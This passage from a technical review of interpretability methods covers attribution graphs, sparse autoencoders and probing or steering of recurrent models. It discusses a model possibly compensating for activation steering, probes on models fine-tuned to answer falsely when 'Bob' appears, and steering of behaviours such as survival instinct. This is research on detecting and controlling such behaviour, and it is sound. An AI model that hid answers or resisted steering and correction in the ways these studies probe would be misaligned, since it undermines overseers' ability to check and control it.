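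The added errors guarantee the exact match on the output, so the match is not evidence that the model works this way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses, which they test by changing features and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing the first feature. When they perturbed the substitute model and the original in the same way, the results were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers.

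The transcoder can also hide steps. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. This made the graph easier to read, but the graph misrepresents the original model if that model really does build up the signal over many layers. On a deliberately garbled request for malware, almost everything at the garbled tokens was unexplained error, so the method could not trace why the model refused.

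Holding attention fixed causes a more basic problem. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Earlier work on two-layer models had explained this step, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a regression here.

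### Explaining attention again

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, put the missing step back. An attention score depends on the vectors at two positions, so if one writes each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_a Σ_b q_a k_b (u_aᵀ W_QK v_b) + remaining terms

The numbers q_a and k_b are the strengths of the features at the attending and earlier positions, and u_a and v_b are their directions. The remaining terms cover constant offsets and anything the features don't capture.

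In the "Aunt Sally" example, some heads at the second "Aunt" responded to names in general and to a feature for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had moved the information about "Aunt" to "Sally" by matching first names with the titles before them. This is recognisably induction, but the model was matching categories as well as identical tokens. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names from the attention calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the heads, but on fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed. This suggests that other heads were compensating, as in the indirect-object circuit.

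Kamath and colleagues' method explains the attention scores at individual positions, but not how those scores compete in the softmax. They also had to switch from transcoders to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so effects that pass through feed-forward layers were no longer linear. They expect the method to extend to all the common forms of attention that they know of.

Researchers can still study feature connections from the weights alone. *Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* lists connections between features in one layer of a Google model without running it. The connections were often somewhat meaningful, and those through the OV matrices were generally easier to interpret than those through the QK matrices. This fits the experience with attribution graphs, where it was also easier to explain what a head copies than where it attends.

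### Replications and a 2026 successor

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind then published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia.

In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced how GPT-2 compares numbers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* later applied cross-layer transcoders to the same mechanism. This method recovered interesting structure with little human guidance, but the structure differed in some ways from the earlier circuit. Goodfire suggests that the differences may come from how sparse substitute models represent a computation. If so, comparing circuits between architectures will be difficult unless researchers use the same method on both.

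In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version further trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They kept the base model's feed-forward layers and trained transcoders to add only the difference between the two versions. With the transcoders added, the base model's top next-token prediction differed from the reasoning model's about 9 to 14% of the time, compared with 39% without them.

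Only about 8% of the features seemed directly related to reasoning. Hu and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features cut the length of the answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The method cannot describe changes in attention, but that matters less here than for induction, because combining the reasoning model's attention with the base model's feed-forward layers produced little sign of reasoning behaviour.

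### What changed between vision and language

Not all of the newer tools fit the convolutional networks where circuit analysis began. A network without attention heads has no QK and OV matrices to separate. Elhage and colleagues point out that the transformer's completely linear residual stream is unusual. Even residual convolutional networks, the nearest equivalent in wide use, apply nonlinear functions to their residual streams, so researchers cannot simply multiply weights across distant layers. Activation patching needs neither attention heads nor a linear residual stream, so it could run directly on a convolutional network. Transcoders might also work there, since they only need to imitate a nonlinear layer, but attribution graphs would need a different way to trace effects between layers.

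| Outcome | Part of the vision programme | Treatment in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Features as directions, connected into circuits | Still the working assumption |
| Kept | Testing an explanation by changing the network | Patching and removing features do the work that hand-set weights did for curve detectors |
| Rebuilt | Reading connections from weights | Researchers separate QK from OV and multiply weights through the residual stream |
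| Rebuilt | One wiring diagram for all inputs | Attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time |
| Dropped | Single neurons as the usual unit | Attention heads replaced them first, then learned features |
| Dropped | Spatial pictures of weights, such as the arc in a curve detector | Transformers for text have no image filters to display |

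## Sparse dictionary learning: finding features from activations alone

The learned features that replaced single neurons in circuit analysis come from sparse dictionary learning. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Training an SAE requires no labels and no knowledge of how the network produced the activations, so it is the easiest interpretability method to move to a new architecture. It is much less certain that the network uses the directions the SAE finds.

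### The encoder, the decoder and the objective

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths z, one for each dictionary entry. The decoder adds up the entries' directions in those proportions:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the two b terms are constant offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, which researchers hope will match a feature of the network. Training adjusts both layers to minimise the average, over all the recorded activations, of

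L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the strengths, weighted by λ. The sum stands in for the number of active entries, which would be more natural to penalise. Barez and colleagues explain that gradient descent can't minimise that number directly, because almost any small change leaves it the same. Researchers usually also fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer, without using fewer entries.

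Suppose the activations have two numbers each and the dictionary has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with no offsets. The activation x = (3, 4) equals both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃. Both codes rebuild it exactly, so their losses come only from the penalty on strengths. The strengths add up to 7 and 5, so with λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, and training favours the code with one entry. The loss falls slightly further if the strength drops from 5 to 4.95, because the error rises by 0.0025 but the penalty falls by 0.005. SAEs of this type therefore tend to underestimate strengths, which is called shrinkage.

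A TopK SAE avoids shrinkage by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest strengths. If its encoder uses the same three directions, the dot products with x are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1 it keeps the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

We can't tell from this arithmetic whether the network had stored one thing or two. If d₁ stood for "red" and d₂ for "triangle", the sparsest code would contain a single entry for red triangles even if the network represented the two separately.

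### From visual neuroscience to language models

The idea began in neuroscience, where Barlow in 1961 and Field in 1994 proposed that brains represent information with a small number of active elements at a time. In 1996 Olshausen and Field learned a sparse dictionary for natural images, and its entries closely resembled the patterns of light and dark that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to (their receptive fields). This was encouraging because the procedure used no information about cells.

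The older methods searched for the best code for each input separately, which takes too long for the activations of a modern language model. An SAE's encoder computes the code in one step. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a shared encoder may find a worse code than a separate search would.

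In 2023, researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of small transformers and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal language. By mid-2024, others were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

### What a new architecture has to supply

An SAE needs a collection of vectors from the same place in the network. A language model supplies one per token at each layer. In an image classifier such as GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), each vector can be the activations of all channels at one image position. A vision transformer supplies one vector per image patch. The method does not depend on attention heads, a fixed computation graph or a single next token.

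Researchers have tried sparse dictionary learning on many kinds of models. Fel and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), designed a variant for large vision models called Archetypal SAE, intended to make dictionaries more stable. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a TopK SAE to a transformer trained on neural recordings. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cover diffusion language models, where the results depend on the denoising step as well as the text.

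The trained dictionary itself does not carry over, because its directions have meaning only in the activation space it came from. Researchers have to train a new SAE for each model, and usually for each layer. They also have to decide where in the model to record activations. The residual stream is the obvious choice in a standard transformer, but Qwen4 has parallel tracks, with no single equivalent.

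### Two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) presents two SAEs for it, one trained on general reasoning problems and one on mathematics. According to the company, these were the first public SAEs for a model of that size. Few outside researchers can run R1, so Goodfire also published databases of the inputs that most strongly activate each dictionary entry. Some dictionary entries correspond to behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking from a failed approach.

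Goodfire then used the entries' directions as steering vectors. With other models, Goodfire starts steering at the first token of the response. This failed with R1, where steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in training that R1 effectively treats them as part of the prompt. As evidence, it reports that tokens with unusually large activations, which normally appear at the start of a response, instead appeared near the end of this opening.

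Strong steering also had an unexpected effect on R1. In most models, turning up an entry for dogs makes the model write more and more about dogs until the text becomes incoherent. For some R1 entries, including one for answering quickly, stronger steering at first brought back the model's original behaviour, and the text became incoherent only at even higher strengths. Goodfire suggests that R1 may detect the disturbance to its activations and compensate for it. If so, developers could find it harder to use steering to suppress dishonest answers in reasoning models.

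That explanation is a guess. Goodfire had not systematically studied how often either effect occurs or why, and its post gives selected examples rather than scores. Those examples don't rule out the possibility that steering also changed which experts the router picked. But both of Goodfire's explanations concern how R1 was trained. If they are right, a dense reasoning model might behave the same way, and an SAE that worked well on an ordinary chat model could still need new steering methods on a reasoning model with the same architecture.

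Goodfire says the first uploaded version of the "logic" SAE was incorrect and that it replaced this version on 17 April, so early results that relied on the SAE may be affected.

### Qwen-Scope: seven models, including hybrids

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers more kinds of architecture. It contains 14 groups of SAEs for seven models, of which five are dense (without experts) and two use a mixture of experts. The team trained SAEs on every layer of each model. The dictionaries have between 32,000 and 128,000 entries, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time.

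Four of the seven models belong to the Qwen3.5 family, in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent. The team could use one training procedure for all seven because every SAE reads the residual stream, which the Qwen3.5 models still have. The state inside the recurrent layers would need its own dictionaries.

In one of several reported applications, the developers used SAE entries to detect toxic text in 13 languages. They counted how often each entry became active on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples per language and selected the few with the largest difference. They then labelled a new text toxic if any selected entry became active anywhere in it. In English, this rule achieved an F1 score above 0.90 on both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. (F1 combines the share of toxic texts found with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and 1 is perfect.) Entries chosen on English examples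 also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. The developers do not compare the rule with a simple probe trained on the raw activations, so we can't tell whether the SAE improved detection over such a probe.

A test of training data had a better control. The team wrote 4,000 synthetic examples to activate safety-related entries that its existing data had missed. Qwen3-8B handled 77.75% of safety test prompts correctly after training on these examples, compared with 72.00% after training on the same number of untargeted synthetic examples.

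The strongest evidence that an entry affects behaviour comes from experiments on endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop. Amplifying certain entries in Qwen3-8B made normal responses repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in responses prone to it. The entries were also active when the model repeated a question at the user's request, so they seem to represent repetition in general rather than a malfunction. The developers then used steering to produce repetitive responses as bad examples during reinforcement learning. This reduced repetition faster and further than ordinary training in three models, including the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

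All these results come from Qwen3 models, which have no recurrent layers. The release shows that SAEs can be trained on the Qwen3.5 hybrids, but these experiments do not test the quality of those SAEs' dictionary entries.

Outside researchers have begun to check Qwen-Scope. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured reconstruction for six of the SAEs, all on the dense Qwen3-8B-Base. A few enormous activations can dominate a squared-error score, and the Qwen team had filtered them out during training. According to the paper, the team did not specify the threshold, which makes the same conditions hard to reproduce. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Qwen-Scope relied on proprietary training data and covers only the residual stream. Its own SAEs for Qwen3 were trained on public data and also cover the outputs of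 attention and feed-forward layers. For the hybrids, Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page lets anyone browse entries from Qwen3.5-2B, but browsing them does not test the SAEs.

### Similar scores from random networks

Researchers often score an SAE by how well automatic descriptions explain its entries. A language model is given an entry's description and new passages with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the marks show where the entry was active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether this score depends on the network having learned anything.

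Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings the explanation and reconstruction scores were similar. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the explanation score fell almost to chance. The score therefore depends on some structure, but that structure can come from the text, because words recur in patterns that a random network may preserve or even make sparser.

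In trained models, but not in random ones, dictionary entries became less tied to particular tokens at later layers, as one would expect if the network was forming more abstract features. The usual scores did not capture this difference. The scores themselves differed more between trained and random networks for the smallest Pythia models, and an earlier study of chess-playing transformers found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

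This is a serious problem for claims about new architectures. For example, a high explanation score on a recurrent model might show only that the model received ordinary text. Running the same procedure on an untrained copy is an easy way to check, and it doesn't require a transformer.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one version they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another they fixed the encoder. In a third they let the directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. On activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, these restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones:

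| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explaining entries automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading a concept from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing a fact by editing entries | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Part of each restricted version still trained on real activations, and a similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so these versions were not pure noise. The result is better evidence against the tests than against SAEs. A fully trained SAE might have found the network's features, but these scores could not prove that it had.

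Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. This suggests that SAEs are least reliable for rare features, which are the ones someone auditing a model for rare but dangerous behaviour would need to find.

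### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If SAEs found the features a network uses, two training runs on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights. For a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their entries across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with the older penalty on activation strengths. According to Barez and colleagues, common and semantically clear entries tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary widely.

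Preserving a model's performance does not guarantee that an SAE's features are reproducible, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states. The paper trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B with different amounts of data and inserted their reconstructions into the model. One design preserved 98.9% of the model's predictive performance, on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%. With a hundredth of the data, it still preserved 98.4%.

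Dictionary size also affects which features an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features. By combining entries from SAEs of different sizes, they showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of a first and found that many entries of the larger dictionary were combinations of entries from a smaller one. A larger dictionary can therefore contain features that a smaller one lacks without being closer to basic units.

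Barez and colleagues describe two common ways the units shift. In feature splitting, an entry for "bank" in a small dictionary may become separate entries for investment banks and river banks in a larger one. In feature absorption, an entry for words beginning with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific entry for "short" includes part of its direction. Splitting can be helpful, but absorption makes an entry an unreliable detector because the feature may be present even when the entry is inactive.

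This instability complicates any comparison between architectures. If two SAEs trained on the same transformer share less than a third of their entries, low overlap between SAEs trained on a transformer and on a state-space model such as Mamba is weak evidence that the architectures differ, unless researchers first measure how much overlap to expect between two runs on the same model.

### The assumptions inside each design

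Part of the disagreement comes from the SAE designs. Each design has a rule for which entries may be active, and each rule suits a particular arrangement of features. Lamsiyah and colleagues make this a central theme of their survey.

| Design | Rule | What the rule suits |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keep the k strongest entries for each input | Inputs that all contain about the same number of features |
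| BatchTopK | Keep the strongest entries across a batch of inputs | Inputs that vary in complexity around a known average |
| JumpReLU | Learn a separate threshold for each entry | Features that count as present above different strengths |
| Matryoshka | Nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones | Concepts that form broad and narrow levels |
| Temporal | Encourage codes to change smoothly between tokens | Meanings that persist across a passage |

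Recovery can be excellent when the assumption holds. In Korznikov and colleagues' simpler experiment, every feature was equally common and the SAEs were given the correct average number of active features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, though it still explained about two thirds of the variance. In another artificial test, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with k set to 20 but 23.4% with k set to 50. A design built around how often features occur recovered all the features when its assumed frequencies covered the real ones, and 3.9% when they did not.

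Nobody knows the right settings for a real network in advance. Barez and colleagues add that most of the evidence about SAE designs comes from Llama and Gemma models. A design may perform best on those models because it suits how they arrange their features, and a recurrent model might arrange them differently.

All the designs in the table also assume that a feature is a single direction whose strength can vary. The success of linear probes and steering vectors supports this for many features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, gives the best-known counterexample. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie around a circle. Each day forward is a turn of about 51 degrees (360/7), so a model can work out "two days after Friday" by turning twice that far. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these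 circles for such calculations. Ordinary SAEs can only approximate a circle with several separate entries, and a researcher who read those one at a time would miss the circle. The team nevertheless used SAEs to find the circles, along with a test for features that cannot be broken down into single directions.

The weekday circle is now disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) collected nearly 50,000 passages ending in a weekday and replaced the final word with each of the seven days in turn, keeping the preceding text the same, to test whether context moves a day around the ring towards its neighbours or shifts all seven together. It concludes that the days form spokes rather than a ring. If it is right, weekdays may fit the single-direction picture better than Engels and colleagues thought. Other counterexamples remain, and Barez and colleagues regard the linear assumption as a useful approximation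 rather than a law. Some newer SAE designs drop the assumption and look for planes or curved surfaces instead.

### Known targets and unknown ones

SAEs have often done worse than simpler tools when researchers already know what they are looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. One method subtracts the average activation for other languages from the average for the target language and adds the difference to the model's activations. It scored 84.5, while the same procedure applied to SAE entries scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

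In text classification, how SAE classifiers compare with probes depends heavily on what information the probes get. SAE classifiers beat probes that used only the last token's activation, but the advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the probes information from every token, which the SAE classifiers already had. The prompt can matter as much. In one study of sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, an SAE-based method improved the score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

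Even a successful intervention can mislead. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along a direction can change a model's answer through a route that is normally dormant. The edit works, but it doesn't reveal how the unmodified model reaches its answer. A further complication for SAEs is that their reconstructions are imperfect, so replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction changes more than the chosen entry. Researchers can avoid this by adding only the change:

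h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

Here h is the original activation, and z and z′ are the strengths before and after the edit.

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these comparisons test the wrong use. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng et al., 2025) makes this argument. A probe needs labels, so it can find only what researchers already thought to look for. A dictionary can suggest that a model has an unexpected feature, and researchers can then test that suggestion by other means. This defence is fair, and most critics accept a version of it. Leask and colleagues say that SAEs may still be useful tools, while Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a practical way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. But this defence gives up the original hope of a complete inventory, and it provides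 little support for concluding that a model lacks a dangerous feature because the dictionary has no entry for it.

By late 2026 the two surveys largely agreed on this narrower role. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a probe when the target is known and with a simple steering vector when the goal is control. They consider SAEs most useful for discovery and for comparisons across many questions, where a reusable dictionary can be worth the effort of training it. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how stable the dictionary entries are across seeds and checking important ones by intervention.

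Some researchers are trying to restore the stronger claim by changing the network rather than the SAE. Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model together with its SAE while keeping the dictionary's directions perpendicular, so that each activation had only one possible code. This makes the features much easier to recover, but they belong to the modified model, so a developer who wants to rely on them has to deploy that model instead of the original.

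## Decoding, probing and steering recurrent language models

The advice to try probes and steering vectors before SAEs comes mostly from work on transformers. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested whether such tools also work on recurrent neural networks (RNNs) in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, published at the AAAI conference in 2025 as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*. They repeated three transformer experiments on Mamba and two of them on RWKV, both modern recurrent architectures. For steering and probing, the study's closest comparison is between Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text.

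### Decoding a prediction before the last layer

The logit lens reads a provisional next-token prediction from a middle layer. It relies on pre-norm residual blocks, which Mamba and RWKV share with almost all recent transformers. Such a block normalises a copy of the residual stream before it computes its update. Since the stream is a running sum, the model's final scores for all tokens are

logits = LayerNorm[h_ℓ + Σ_(k≥ℓ) F_k(h_k)] W_U

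Here h_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, and F_k(h_k) is the update that layer k adds, whether it uses attention or recurrence. W_U, the unembedding matrix, turns a vector into one score per token. The logit lens simply leaves out the updates still to come:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

This is crude, because the missing updates may not average out to zero, and early layers may represent a prediction along different directions from late ones. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned matrix and offset for each layer:

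TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training brings the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. *QLENS* (2025) explains that the offset b_ℓ learns the average update that the logit lens omits. The rest of the correction is linear, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that it therefore misses information that affects the answer only after a later nonlinear step.

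None of these formulas involves attention. The original transformer of 2017 normalised after each addition, and Paulo and colleagues think it is unclear whether the lenses make sense for that design. In this respect, Mamba is closer to a current transformer than the original transformer is. The lenses may work less well on Kimi K3 and Qwen4, which alter the running sum itself.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3b. They measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers.

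In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses returned the token the model had just read instead of a guess at the next one. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores ("tied embeddings"), so the vector for "like" matches "like" better than any other token before the layers have changed it much. The logit lens had much higher perplexity in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV's, although the two were similar in later layers. Even with the tuned lens, Mamba's perplexity was higher than that of RWKV or the transformer Pythia at the same relative depth, which Paulo and colleagues tentatively attribute to the tied embeddings. Transformers can have tied embeddings too, so this difference is weak evidence about recurrence.

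### Steering with a difference of means

For steering, Paulo and colleagues used a set of two-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as whether the model consents to being changed. Each question appears once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer. The steering vector for a layer is the difference between the average activations at the answer letter:

v_ℓ = E[h_ℓ | z] − E[h_ℓ | not z]

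where z means that the answer shows the behaviour. They added m·v_ℓ to the stream, with m usually between −3 and 3, after fine-tuning the models that were not already chat models on conversations.

Steering had the largest effect in the middle layers. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba 2.8b, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. These figures use the best layer for each value of m, so the effects might be smaller if the layer were fixed in advance.

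At 7 billion parameters, RWKV-v5 responded less to steering than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more predictably. Increasing the steering strength m in Llama 2 sometimes reversed the effect. The two models were trained differently, so architecture may not explain these differences.

### Steering through the recurrent state

Recurrent models can also be steered through their recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of means for the state s_ℓ and added it to the state, which changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but always a smaller effect than the sum of the two separate effects.

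They attribute this to overlap between the two routes. The state takes its input from the stream, so a vector added to the stream also ends up in the state. The overlap can keep the effects from adding only because the processing downstream is nonlinear. A model's output probabilities level off as they approach 0 or 1, and Mamba's rules for updating its state depend on the input that the steering has changed.

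An advantage of state steering is that one edit can influence a whole response, because the model carries its state forward. Activation steering usually adds its vector at every token. If the A factors of the state update are held fixed, an edit v made after token t becomes A_(t+k) … A_(t+1) v after k more tokens. Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV-v5 for a story about dogs and edited the state once, at the last token before the response. A vector from the single pair "Use French" and "Write in English" produced a story in French about a dog named Harry. Another vector, meant to produce the style of a text message, produced only "U ok?" when its strength was doubled. These are selected examples, so we can't infer from them how often such edits succeed.

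### Probing a model that answers "Bob" falsely

The third experiment tested whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Mamba 2.8b and BTLM on eleven tasks. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, counting only cases where Alice's and Bob's answers should differ.

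The score, AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe based on a difference of means scored 0.78 on average in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, scored 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM. For another version of logistic regression, the main table lists 0.76 for Mamba and 0.52 for BTLM, but the 0.52 is probably an error, because BTLM's scores on the individual tasks average 0.71.

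The averages combine very different results across tasks. Logistic regression was nearly perfect on sentiment in both models (0.97 and 0.96) but no better than chance on squaring numbers. Yet Mamba itself scored 0.77 on hard squaring questions when it answered as Alice. Mamba may never compute the true square when Bob is present, or the probes may have learned something from the easy questions that does not apply to hard ones.

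Paulo and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's questions without examples of them. They measured how far the probes' outputs across all layers differed from their usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. With difference-of-means probes, this detector scored 0.82 in Mamba and 0.85 in BTLM.

These probes transferred from Alice to Bob and from easy to hard questions, but always within one task, so it would be a mistake to call them lie detectors. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truthfulness probes transfer poorly between tasks and that sparse probes for different tasks rely on almost entirely different parts of the activations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes that were nearly perfect on simple factual statements classified the negated versions backwards at layers 4 to 10. A model that hides an answer without having been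 trained to, and with no name in the prompt to trigger it, may also represent the truth differently from one that researchers trained to make errors.

### How much one matched pair can show

Paulo and colleagues conclude that the methods "largely work 'out-of-the-box'" on recurrent models. That seems right for the methods they tried, and it is good evidence against the worry that existing tools would be useless on models without attention.

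The lenses, steering vectors and probes were all applied to the residual stream, which Mamba shares with transformers. Only state steering acted on the recurrent state, which transformers lack. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and the steering comparison included only one pair trained on the same data. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which the strength of steering varied substantially with the architecture and the layer, so the difference between 0.15 and 0.2 could easily change with another pair. Paulo and colleagues also left circuit analysis to future work, although the lack of attention heads should matter most there.

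### Amplifying activations inside Mamba

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, use "steering" to mean multiplying activations in one layer by a constant to raise benchmark scores. This only strengthens what the layer already computes, whereas a steering vector pushes a model towards a chosen behaviour.

They argue that Mamba forces information through a few dominant "activation subspaces". To find this bottleneck, they decomposed each layer's weights and looked for a spike in the entropy of the decomposition, which they found at layer 20 of the 24-layer Mamba-130M. They kept the 668 of 768 subspaces there that varied most with the input, then set each to zero in turn. For 435 of them, this cut next-token accuracy by at least 2%, and they multiplied those by 5. They multiplied another 155, whose removal made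 little difference, by 2. In total they amplified 590 of the 768 subspaces, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a few dominate.

Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, without tuning for each task. Mamba-130M's score rose from 84% to 92% on a test of finding one fact in a 1,000-token text. The evidence on instruction following is less convincing. The researchers claim a gain of 17.5% in the text, but in their table comparing layers, steering layer 20 gives 72.5%, the same score as the unmodified model. Steering the layers around it lowered the score to between 59% and 69%. The table therefore shows that layer 20 is the safest of these layers to amplify, but not that amplifying it helps.

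Mohan and colleagues also trained Stable-Mamba, a redesigned model that did better on long-context tests. It combines seven changes, so its success can't confirm the bottleneck account. In their conference slides, they report that the bottleneck lies between 83% and 90% of the way through five Mamba models of different sizes, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters.

### Reading the state itself

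The logit lens cannot read a recurrent state, which has a different size from the residual stream and its own coordinates. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, got round this with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had introduced for transformers. It averages, over many texts, how a small change in an internal vector changes the last layer's output:

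J_ℓ = E[∂z/∂s_ℓ]

Here s_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ and z is the last layer's output, summed over the current and later tokens. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ converts it into the last layer's coordinates, where the model's own output stage can decode it. The same method works for the stream, with h_ℓ in place of s_ℓ.

Wang and Reid tested whether lenses could recover an intermediate concept needed for the model's answer. To complete "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", a model might first retrieve the concept of Seattle. The scores below are for Mamba-2 2.7B. A score of 1 means the concept always ranked first at some layer, and a score of 0 means it never reached the top 100.

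| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens, stream | Jacobian lens, state | Jacobian lens, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual mapping | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
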